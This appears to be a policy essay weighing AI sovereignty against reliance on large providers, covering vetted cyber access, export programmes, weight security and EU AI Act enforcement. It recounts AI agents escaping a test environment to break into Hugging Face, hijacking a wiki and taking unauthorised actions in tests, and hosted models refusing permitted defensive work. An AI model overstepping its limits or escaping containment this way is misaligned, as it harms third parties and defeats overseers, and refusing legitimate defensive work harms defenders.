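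Politics may also narrow the choice. The University of Surrey, presenting the paper by Woodward and Rogoyski, mentions reports that Washington has considered limiting Americans' use of open models from China. If allies had to follow, Washington would control both a country's main supply and its fallback. This is a better argument for open-weight models from Europe or a third country than anything in the forensic episode, but it depends on a restriction that the United States had only reportedly considered.

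### Could providers simply let defenders in?

Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. He also said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after American models refused, though SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this was one developer's claim.

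Hugging Face's caveat is easier to defend than Sacks's conclusion. A responder might submit malicious code to understand an attack, but a criminal could submit the same code to improve it. A provider that dropped the safeguard would help both. If the problem is that the provider doesn't know who is asking, it could verify users' identities.

Anthropic was already doing this in July through its Cyber Verification Program. By Anthropic's description at the time, security professionals could apply for free to get fewer interruptions on Opus and Sonnet. The programme did not cover Fable, so membership might have helped Hugging Face with only one of the two models it tried. Hugging Face did not mention the programme in its July disclosure. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a similar scheme after the break-in and urged other defenders to apply.

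Anthropic has since widened its programme. As of October, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers three tiers, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. That is a long wait during an attack, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about four days, so a defender would need to apply beforehand. Approved users may still have some requests refused.

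For a company in Hugging Face's position, this would remove much of the problem, but a foreign government would still have reasons to hesitate. Members of the programme must generally let Anthropic retain their data, so they lose the privacy that Hugging Face gained by working on its own machines. Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. According to noze's *Fable 5 redeployed* (2026), Anthropic restored Mythos 5 on 1 July only for American defenders. Vetted access therefore deals with the refusals but leaves a foreign ministry dependent on the same company and the same government as before.

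Lee, who helped write the security chiefs' post-mortem, says, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right about emergencies, but for ordinary work vetted access may still give a defender the stronger model. An organisation can arrange both vetted access and a tested fallback model.

### Guidance now, European models later

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, responded to the episode with a list of demands. It first published its statement as *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own*. That title does not fit the text, in which the alliance tells European firms to defend themselves, for now, with models that Europe doesn't own. A later version has a more accurate title, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*.

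The Alliance's immediate demand is for ENISA and the national computer security incident response teams to tell small firms which models are adequate for defensive work, including non-European ones, how to run them without an outgoing network connection, and where a human must stay involved. The Alliance argues that open-weight models with comparable hacking skills are making automated attacks possible for ordinary criminals, so a firm with twenty employees will need AI to defend itself. This demand follows closely from Hugging Face's experience, and meeting it would cost little.

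The longer-term demands are much more expensive. The Alliance complains that the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU law still under negotiation, deals with data centres but barely addresses who will build the models that run in them. It wants public money "at an unprecedented scale" for European models, with defence against hacking as an explicit aim. It also wants public buyers to commit part of their security spending to European products in advance, and expects this to achieve more than any subsidy. A developer with a guaranteed customer can borrow and hire before it has anything to sell.

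The link between the break-in and the case for a European replacement is weaker. The Alliance writes that a company under attack on a Friday evening needs a capable model to analyze its logs. It also writes that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 now approach the leading American systems, cost less and lack the guardrails that block such work. If so, the company can already get what it needs, and the case for a European replacement has to rest on something else, such as distrust of Chinese developers or the wish for a European industry.

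### Several teams or a few champions

Supporters of European or allied AI also disagree about who should get the money. The Alliance wants governments to spread it over several teams and warns against backing a single European champion. But Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said, "We have to back champions and not spread our bets" (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). The two were not answering each other, as Gomez spoke on 23 June, before the break-in, in response to the American order against Anthropic's models.

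Gomez calls renting AI from foreign providers a risk to national security and thinks democracies need control over the whole chain, from data centres and chips to models. He accepts that most countries cannot own every layer, so he argues that each should have a champion in infrastructure and find several partners abroad for what it lacks. Allies would then share a small number of strong companies. He also warns against building any system with a single point of failure. This warning is in some tension with backing champions, since a country that relies on one champion for its models has a single point of failure. He would presumably answer that an alliance has more than one champion.

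The disagreement depends on how much a useful model costs. In an invented example, a model able to compete with the best costs €20 billion, and a group of allies can raise €25 billion. They could build it by funding one developer, but not by giving five teams €5 billion each. If the allies only want a model that can read attack logs, and that costs €2 billion, all five teams could build one, and the allies would still have four if one team failed or a foreign company bought it. The example shows why Gomez's plan suits Wildberger's aim of competing at the frontier, and why the Alliance's plan suits the need that Hugging Face discovered in July. However, the Alliance also wants frontier models, and doesn't explain how several teams would each reach the necessary scale.

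Gomez's plan would also leave many countries with a foreign supplier. If Germany relied on a Canadian company, Ottawa could in principle do what Washington did in June. Cohere reduces that danger by letting customers run its models in their own data centres, even on machines cut off from the internet. Cohere says it then has no remote access and cannot revoke the service. The protection comes from running the model locally, as it did for Hugging Face with GLM-5.2.

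### Who sells the alternative

Many of the people who recommend an alternative to the big American labs also sell one. Gomez's customers would include the governments he is advising, and Cohere is an obvious candidate for champion. In April it announced a deal to acquire the German company Aleph Alpha, two months after Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI. The Financial Times put the combined company's value at about $20 billion. The Alliance's members supply security services, and in its statement it envisions thousands of small firms building products on a European model. Delangue's company is built around open models, and he opposed American restrictions on them before the attack.

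Delangue and Gomez can be right despite their commercial interests. Anyone can check Delangue's complaint about refusals against Anthropic's description of what Fable blocks, and the June order showed that the risk of losing access, which Gomez had raised, was real. Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest too, because a defender who joins a vetted-access programme remains their customer. These interests matter most when an advocate goes from describing a real problem to recommending a particular product.

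In *Rogue AI is a wake-up call for UK digital sovereignty*, Mark Boost (2026) urges Britain to end its over-reliance on "sovereign-washed" cloud providers, whose claims to sovereignty he considers hollow. Boost is chief executive of Civo, and Civo's *Who really controls your data?* advertises a cloud hosted and operated entirely within the United Kingdom. Such a cloud might protect customers from foreign courts. But OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in its data-processing software, and the same software would have had the same flaws in a British data centre.

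## The case for relying on a few large providers

The United States government promotes the big American AI companies' products abroad. Its officials argue that other countries gain more sovereignty by buying and using American technology. Several economists and think tanks, some of them European, also advise against building everything at home, mainly because of the cost. Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI would prefer a small number of developers, since a few labs are easier to guard and monitor.

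### The American export programme

President Trump created the export programme by executive order in July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), invites companies to form consortia and offer complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Its stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries and securing America's "continued technological dominance".

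Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made the case to foreign buyers in New Delhi in February. Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that complete self-containment is "unrealistic for any country" because the technology has so many complicated layers, and that a country that insists on it may spend years failing while others are already using AI. He advised governments to adopt the best components now while their national champions develop their own. He said American companies could build the infrastructure and the buyer would own it: "They build it; it's yours." He also denied that the United States wanted vendor lock-in, in which a customer cannot leave a supplier without great expense.

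Hardly anyone disputes the point about self-containment. Kratsios's claim that American AI services are more secure than their competitors' is weaker. He cited industry benchmarks without naming one, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face five months later. "It's yours" cannot be true of a hosted model, and whether it is true of a data centre depends on the contract, because the order leaves each consortium to propose who will build, own and operate the data centres.

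The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the chosen consortia get faster export-control reviews and priority for federal financing. *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (Free Press Journal, 2026) points out that they do not get an export contract. It is therefore too early to tell how many governments want the packages. In June, *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had urged the administration not to let the programme merely approve deals that companies would make anyway.

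In a statement from the Department of Commerce (2026), a senior trade official openly acknowledged the US government's own interest, saying American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI". A writer who attended the Delhi summit argues in Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* that American officials were trying to meet the demand for sovereign AI without conceding that the worry behind it was justified. That was easier to do in February, when a cut-off was still hypothetical.

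### Training and security as fixed costs

The economic argument is that a large provider can spread the fixed cost of training over more customers. A frontier model costs a great deal to train, but each additional use costs very little, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could.

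Much of a lab's security spending is fixed. The lab has to vet its staff, guard its data centres, watch its networks at night and pay people to try to break in, whether it has one million users or a hundred million.

In a hypothetical example, five countries have 20 million AI users each, and protecting a lab against a foreign intelligence service costs €500 million a year. If the countries share one provider, protection costs €5 per user. If each builds its own lab and protects it equally well, the total is €2.5 billion, or €25 per user. Their finance ministers might well refuse to spend that much and split the original €500 million five ways, leaving each lab with €100 million. That might pay for guards and a night shift, but not for the specially isolated machines that would keep out a determined spy. The five countries would then spend as much as they would have on a shared provider,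 but a foreign intelligence service could steal from any of their labs.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, and doubts that scattered national projects in the low billions will change much. Martens (2024), an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, already considered the cost of catching up prohibitive for EU budgets. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency "too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, simply impossible".

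The Center for European Policy Analysis estimates that European digital sovereignty would cost €3.6 trillion over ten years. Ostertag (2026), in *Pursuing Digital Sovereignty Could Cost Europe an Estimated $4.2T Over 10 Years*, uses this estimate to argue that Europe should build partnerships with allies instead. Ostertag, who works for the Washington think tank ITIF, equates the sum to 20 per cent of the EU's annual GDP, or about 2 per cent a year over the decade, which is still enormous. The estimate covers complete independence, including chip factories, software and digital services. It is a good argument against attempting that, but CNAS found in August that almost no one is building the full stack.

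*The smart second mover*, by Saa-Requejo and a co-author, makes a more useful case for Europe. The post calls building a "sovereign" AI a costly mistake, partly because nobody knows which layer of the industry will earn the profits and partly because energy costs two to three times as much in Europe as in America. It argues that Europe should instead let others pay to train the models and apply them on a large scale, as America and Germany did with British inventions in the nineteenth century. To keep Europe able to leave a provider, it would use EU law to make model providers offer standard interfaces and let customers take their data elsewhere.

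One reply to the fixed-cost argument is that the costs may change. In March 2025, Martens (2025) described a shift from expensive initial training to cheaper methods, including training small models on the outputs of large ones. This shift helps a country that is content to follow, though it still needs a large model to learn from. It is less helpful to Wildberger, who wants to compete at the frontier.

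Avoiding duplication is also a reason for countries to share a lab, which need not be American. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* argues for a joint public lab and criticizes fragmented national projects in much the same terms as people who want Europe to buy from abroad. In the example, the five countries would pay €5 per user for protection whether they rented from an American company or owned a lab together.

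Finally, economies of scale lower a provider's costs. The provider may keep the savings, but competition has so far led providers to pass many of them on to customers. The OECD found that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. It adds that AI agents use far more computation per task, so a customer's bill may rise anyway. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers but warns that economies of scale may concentrate the market further. Falling prices therefore support relying on several large providers, but are only weak evidence for relying on one.

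### Stronger models for defenders

Defenders want the strongest models because those models are good at finding and fixing software flaws. A country that relies on weaker models may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger model finds. In the July test, the best closed models beat Kimi K3 at exploiting browser flaws, which gives this worry some support. But the test measured exploitation, and a programmer can often fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

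How much a country loses also depends on whose software it runs. If Microsoft uses a frontier model to find and repair a flaw in Windows, every ministry that installs the update is safer, even if it has never bought an AI model. But if a tax authority wrote its own program to process returns, its staff have to check that program for flaws themselves, and they would do it better with a stronger model.

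Defenders can use the strongest models only if the provider lets them, and neither ENISA nor Hugging Face could count on that. The defensive argument is a good reason to seek access to those models, but not a reason to go without a fallback. Advocates of sovereignty also want AI for defence. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness*, for example, lists AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure among the things Europe should do immediately.

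### More labs, more places to steal from

A model that is valuable to defenders is also worth stealing, and every new frontier lab has another set of weights that could be stolen. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western developers should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them.

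One theft is enough to put a dangerous model in the wrong hands, and the chance of at least one theft rises with the number of labs. Suppose that each well-protected lab has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year and that thefts are independent. With five such labs, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the five labs had to split one security budget and each had a 20 per cent chance of a theft, the figure would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

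However, a single lab would be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones put together. If concentration raised the single lab's risk from 5 per cent to more than 23 per cent, its risk would exceed the combined risk of five well-protected labs. Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger. It tentatively concludes that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

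If intruders who got into a lab also took its customers' data, one break-in at a shared provider would expose 100 million people, compared with 20 million at a national lab. If every lab were equally well protected, with a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, an average of 5 million people would be exposed annually under either arrangement (5 per cent of 100 million, or five times 5 per cent of 20 million). Sharing a provider would replace several possible medium-sized disasters with one possible large one. The shared provider is therefore safer on average only if it is better protected, which is why the budget matters so much to the argument.

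Money may not be enough, however. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, a lab may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its weights. This favours labs in countries with strong security services, although the US government could help several labs, not just one. A lab that relies on American agencies for protection is also presumably less able to refuse their requests, which is a drawback for foreign customers.

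The argument about theft applies only to labs with weights worth stealing. It counts against Wildberger's plan for a European frontier model, but not against a tax authority signing a second contract with an existing lab, which creates no new weights. It also doesn't count against running an open-weight model, because thieves can already download the weights.

### Fewer labs to supervise

AI safety researchers also argue, according to Vipra and Korinek, that a small number of developers is easier to monitor and that rivals in a hurry may skimp on safety. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of concentrated power, accepts that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate among many developers.

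Few people have the skills to supervise frontier labs. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days at OpenAI, and they would have even less time for each lab if they had to cover twenty.

But rival labs do some of the supervising. Forethought points out that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and a sole developer would have had no rival's disclosure to respond to.

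Vipra and Korinek also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. They propose treating the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on quality, prices and access. This could work well for a government with authority over the lab. The EU has some power over American labs because they want to sell in its market. A small country elsewhere mostly has to trust supervision by the US government, which also issued the June order that cut off foreigners.

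### A supplier that can afford to lose a customer

A dominant supplier has little reason to please a small state. Vipra and Korinek note that companies have less incentive to improve their products when customers cannot easily switch. Similarly, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration hesitate to restrict access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has said that "it is never a good idea to have one option."

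The Commerce Department was due to publish new chip controls three days after naming its export consortia. The controls, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), require a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to other users. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Brazilian company building a data centre in São Paulo needs a licence that an American-owned competitor there may not.

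These controls are hard to reconcile with the sales pitch, though there may be good security reasons for them. In Delhi, Kratsios had praised Trump for repealing an earlier rule that put partner countries in "a supposed second tier". The November document formally rescinds that rule but places new restrictions on five countries.

Buyers have the most influence before they sign. A country that takes chips, data systems, models, security and applications from one consortium may have to replace several of them at once if it later wants to leave. The programme's second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, makes this easier to avoid by letting companies offer just the layers a deal needs. A government could test Kratsios's promise about lock-in by asking for a contract that lets it replace the model and keep everything else.

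*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43 per cent of organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken an American cut-off seriously before it happened. He still considers complete independence too expensive and recommends controlling a few key points.

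### Savings for the market, risk for one country

Sharing a provider can be efficient for the market as a whole but leave one of the countries that depend on it worse off. In the earlier example, each country saves €400 million a year on security by sharing. Suppose a cut-off would cost one of them €10 billion. If the chance of a cut-off is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is €100 million and sharing is worth it. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is €500 million and the country would do better with its own lab. The arrangement could still be efficient for the market as a whole, because the five countries together would save €2 billion a year.

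The example leaves out the cost of training, which would make a national lab far more expensive. It also leaves out cheaper forms of protection, such as a fallback model. It still shows why a country's relations with Washington matter as much as the provider's costs, since Canada and Brazil could reasonably make different decisions even if they paid the same price for the same model.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches a way to share the costs without giving one country sole control. Member countries would fund a common project, with half its data centres in the United States. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leader would have access to kill switches for the data centres. This might reassure the founders. But a country outside the group would still be a customer, and more governments than before could cut off its access if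 any founder could use the kill switches alone.

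## The case that self-sufficiency does not itself reduce security risk

The main objection to Wildberger's inference is that a change of ownership does not itself make an AI system more secure. Security depends on how people build the system, what they isolate it from and how closely they monitor it. For example, engineers have to keep the models they test away from the internet, whoever owns the lab. Replacing a foreign owner with a domestic one changes who may give the staff orders and who may shut the system down, but it can leave these security practices unchanged.

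In *How to Create a Path to Real AI Sovereignty*, security strategist Lboukili (2026) compares two imaginary organisations. The first hosts its AI entirely on domestic machines, at considerable cost, but a vendor owns the model and decides what goes into it. If the vendor ends the licence, the organisation must delete the model from its own machines. The second uses a foreign cloud, but it has tested the model's behaviour itself, keeps its own audit records and encryption keys, and employs people who could move the work to another vendor. Lboukili thinks the second organisation has far more control.

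The comparison is a little biased because she gives all the good habits to the second organisation. The first could also test its model and hire skilled staff, and the second would still have lost the Anthropic models in June, whatever its contract said. But the example shows that a government can pay for domestic hosting and get very little security in return.

Of the five harms, ownership protects most directly against loss of service, since a foreign government can't withdraw a model that another country owns and runs. It also helps when foreign authorities use their own laws to demand customers' files from a company. Both harms begin with a government's decision, and ownership protects much less against intruders, stolen weights or a model that escapes control.

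### Would a domestic lab have escaped?

Security practitioners who studied the July break-in found most of it familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane" and describes only the agents' autonomy as new. OpenAI's models left the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software that OpenAI hosted internally, then relied heavily on exposed credentials. The security company GitGuardian thinks that, apart from the attacker's identity, the incident report could describe any breach of the past decade. Rapid7, another security company, recommends the familiar remedies of giving programs that process data only the permissions they need and separating them so that an intruder who takes over one does not gain access to the others.

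GitGuardian and Rapid7 sell security products, so they benefit from describing the problem as one that existing products can address. Still, a German lab could also leave credentials where an agent can find them, and its software would also have undiscovered flaws.

Isolation is also easy to get wrong. Earlier in 2026, the security company Check Point found that OpenAI had blocked ordinary web traffic in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, but not DNS queries, the look-ups that turn a website's name into an address. Check Point's researchers used those queries to get data out and send commands back in. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February, and there is no evidence that anyone had abused it, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. Engineers at a domestic lab would have to think of the same obscure channel to block it.

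The outsiders who used Mythos in April got in through contractors and suppliers, as did Cathedral in October. A domestic lab would have contractors and suppliers too, and might depend on them more than an established lab does. Lboukili notes that organisations often rely on outside help while they design and set up AI systems, before they have built up their own skills.

Public ownership does not guarantee security either. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body with no product to sell, ran a fictional hacking scenario 122 times with agents based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In ten runs, or about one in twelve, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's agent, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape like OpenAI's, but it wrote that some had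 engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

A European lab could have avoided the July accident if its models had been too weak to break out. But Wildberger wants a lab that competes at the frontier, and such a lab would need to run the same dangerous tests. Europe would then have its own source of accidents and still be exposed to those in California.

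Such a lab would also have to protect its weights better than anyone has so far. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's widely used five-level scale for weight security. That level should keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers who work for a government. Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic described state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard. A European lab might do better if its government paid for the protection and insisted on it, but so might an American lab.

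### What "sovereign" products change

Most governments that want more control over AI buy at least part of it from companies that sell "sovereign" products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such products reduce dependence. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), reviewed the flagship offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. They used public announcements, company blogs and press reports, and counted only initiatives explicitly about sovereignty. An Nvidia data centre, for example, counted only if Nvidia or an official partner called it an "AI factory". They then reviewed smaller companies around the world, less systematically.

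By June 2026, Nvidia AI factories had been found in 25 countries. These are ready-made data centres, often run by the national telecoms company, and they let a country keep its data at home. They also tie the country to Nvidia, because switching to AMD's or Intel's chips would mean rewriting a lot of code. OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its programme for countries. Its partners get tools adapted to their languages and, in some cases, local data centres to run them, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying model. OpenAI can also change its plans, and by July it had shelved its Stargate data-centre project in Britain.

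The three cloud companies sell sovereignty in several strengths:

- Clouds that the American company runs itself, with extra controls. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes the data unreadable to Microsoft. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an implicit admission that American law still reaches them.
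- Clouds that a local partner runs on American technology. In France, S3NS, which belongs mostly to the defence group Thales, uses Google's, and a joint venture called Bleu uses Microsoft's. The partner controls administrative access, which is meant to block demands from foreign authorities.
- Clouds with no connection to the provider's global network, mainly for defence and critical infrastructure. These should survive a cut-off, though the researchers mention doubts about how disconnected some of them really are.

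The smaller companies also depend on foreign suppliers. Sovereign Australia AI offers data centres and models for the Australian market but relies on Nvidia's chips. Developers who adapt AI to a local language mostly start from an American open-weight model. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big American companies' offerings "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on those companies. They advise governments to build domestic capacity only where it is critical and to consider open-weight models. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Meinhardt's co-author James Landay compares switching AI providers to changing cable companies, which is hard enough for a household, while a country would have to move its entire AI infrastructure. He adds that governments can become more independent by funding their own startups.

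The finding agrees with the CNAS index, but "often" is not a measured share. The researchers chose products by how companies market them, so they would have missed a system that a ministry quietly built for itself and did not call sovereign. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Landay consults for Google. The researchers state that they worked independently. Their findings on lock-in do not reflect well on the donors, though their advice to accept some dependence on American providers is in the donors' interest.

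The study gives governments good reason to doubt that a sovereign product will make them self-sufficient, but it does not measure security, so it cannot show whether such a product is easier or harder to break into. S3NS presumably inherits any flaws in Google's technology, but its own staff decide who gets an administrator's password, and they could be more or less careful than Google's staff.

### Audits and evaluators inside the labs

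If the danger comes from how a lab works, a government needs to find out how it works and get the lab to fix what is wrong. Outside evidence that a provider is secure, called assurance, can come from audits, tests, inspections or incident reports. After the July break-in, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance argued that such evidence is needed because "self-reporting by the party at fault is not verification".

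An auditor can check the routine controls that failed in 2026, such as who holds which credentials and which suppliers can reach internal systems. But an audit describes the lab only at the time of the visit, and someone can expose a new credential the week after. Foreign customers will also learn little from an audit unless they see the findings.

Evaluators who work inside a lab can see more than visiting auditors. The researchers who investigated the July break-in had only six days at OpenAI and did not examine the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. An evaluator based there permanently would have had time to examine that attack too.

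The evaluators' weakness is that the lab invites them in and can influence what they publish. The investigators at OpenAI said they had noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions, but a German ministry would have to take their word for that.

### What European law adds

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate AI models without waiting for an invitation, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026).

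The AI Office started using its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the providers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Brussels had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

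The work needs more people than the Office has. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), though Fortune reports that the Commission is adding 38 people to the Office.

The law's reach is also uncertain. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to keep quiet. But the duty begins when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage in July. The Act also exempts models that serve only scientific research and development, and a lab might argue that this exemption covers a prototype under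 test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests at all. Lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The July break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, but the next accident might involve only a prototype.

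Even under a reporting duty, a company also can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. OpenAI has filed an EU report about agents that took over a German wiki, but outside researchers had discovered the takeover, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Incident reports therefore work best alongside evaluators or inspectors who look for unnoticed incidents.

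State AI security institutes do some of that scrutiny, and they can share the work. In 2025 the AI Office and its counterparts in other countries tested agents together, and the Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). These tests measure what a model can do, so they would not have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert.

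### Who can make a lab open its doors

Supporters of a domestic lab can reasonably reply that assurance works only if somebody can make the lab cooperate, and a foreign government often can't. A German court could order a lab in Heidelberg to admit inspectors, but to enter a lab in San Francisco, the same inspectors would need the company's consent or help from the American authorities.

The British institute's experience supports this answer. It gets its models under voluntary agreements with the labs. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* adds that Washington's June order reportedly reached the institute while it was evaluating the Anthropic models. The order interrupted another government's safety checks, perhaps unintentionally. In the spring, the Commission asked for access to Mythos and did not get it. IAPP reported that the Commission's spokesman said at the time that it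 would secure access, if needed, once its powers took effect in August.

That remark also points to a weakness in the case for a domestic lab, because the Commission expected to gain power over an American company without owning one. It can threaten to close a large market. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July, before its powers took effect. A country of five million people outside the EU cannot make a comparable threat, so the argument for a domestic provider is stronger there, though it is also less able to afford one.

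Governments don't always use the power they have. The US government has more legal authority over OpenAI than any European government does, and the July accident happened anyway. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the accident as evidence that the rules on sharing information need to improve. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser quoted by Faisal, thinks the labs could do much more about security and should be required to.

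A European government might be stricter, but it could also be tempted to be lenient with a company it had funded. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that governments back many of the most advanced sovereign AI companies. An inspector who found serious faults at one of them would embarrass the ministry that had chosen it.

A state's jurisdiction over a provider is most useful when the provider holds the country's data. If Germany's tax authority sent tax returns to a lab in Heidelberg, the state could examine the lab's access records and force it to fix security flaws. But if a state only hosts a foreign company's closed model, its inspectors can enter the data centre and still need the company's permission to examine the weights.

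### Checking providers while being able to leave them

Each additional provider must be inspected, so diversification and security inspections compete for money and staff. Suppose a thorough inspection takes six specialists two months, and a government has only six specialists. It can inspect one provider every two months, or each of three providers every six months. With three providers, a forgotten credential could stay exposed for up to four months longer.

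But a regulator's threat to recall a model is more credible when the model's users have a real alternative. If the Commission recalled the model that reads a country's tax returns, refunds would stop just as they would after an order from Washington. The Commission would therefore hesitate, and the lab would know it. If the tax authority could move to a second provider within days, the threat would be believable. The authority could also insist on audit rights in its contracts, because it could leave a lab that refused.

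Diversification also needs assurance, because without it the tax authority's director cannot know whether the second lab is any more careful than the first. France's SecNumCloud qualification, which S3NS and Bleu are seeking, addresses both assurance and dependence, since it is the country's highest standard for cloud security and also keeps data under European law. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance also wants both enforcement and European models.

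Building a frontier lab would strain that combination more than signing a second contract would, because the lab would need people who understand how these systems fail, and the AI Office is trying to hire them too.

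## Whether a security problem can end in a cut-off

A security problem at a lab can cut off foreign customers even without a break-in, as the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

### From launch to suspension in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which refused most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

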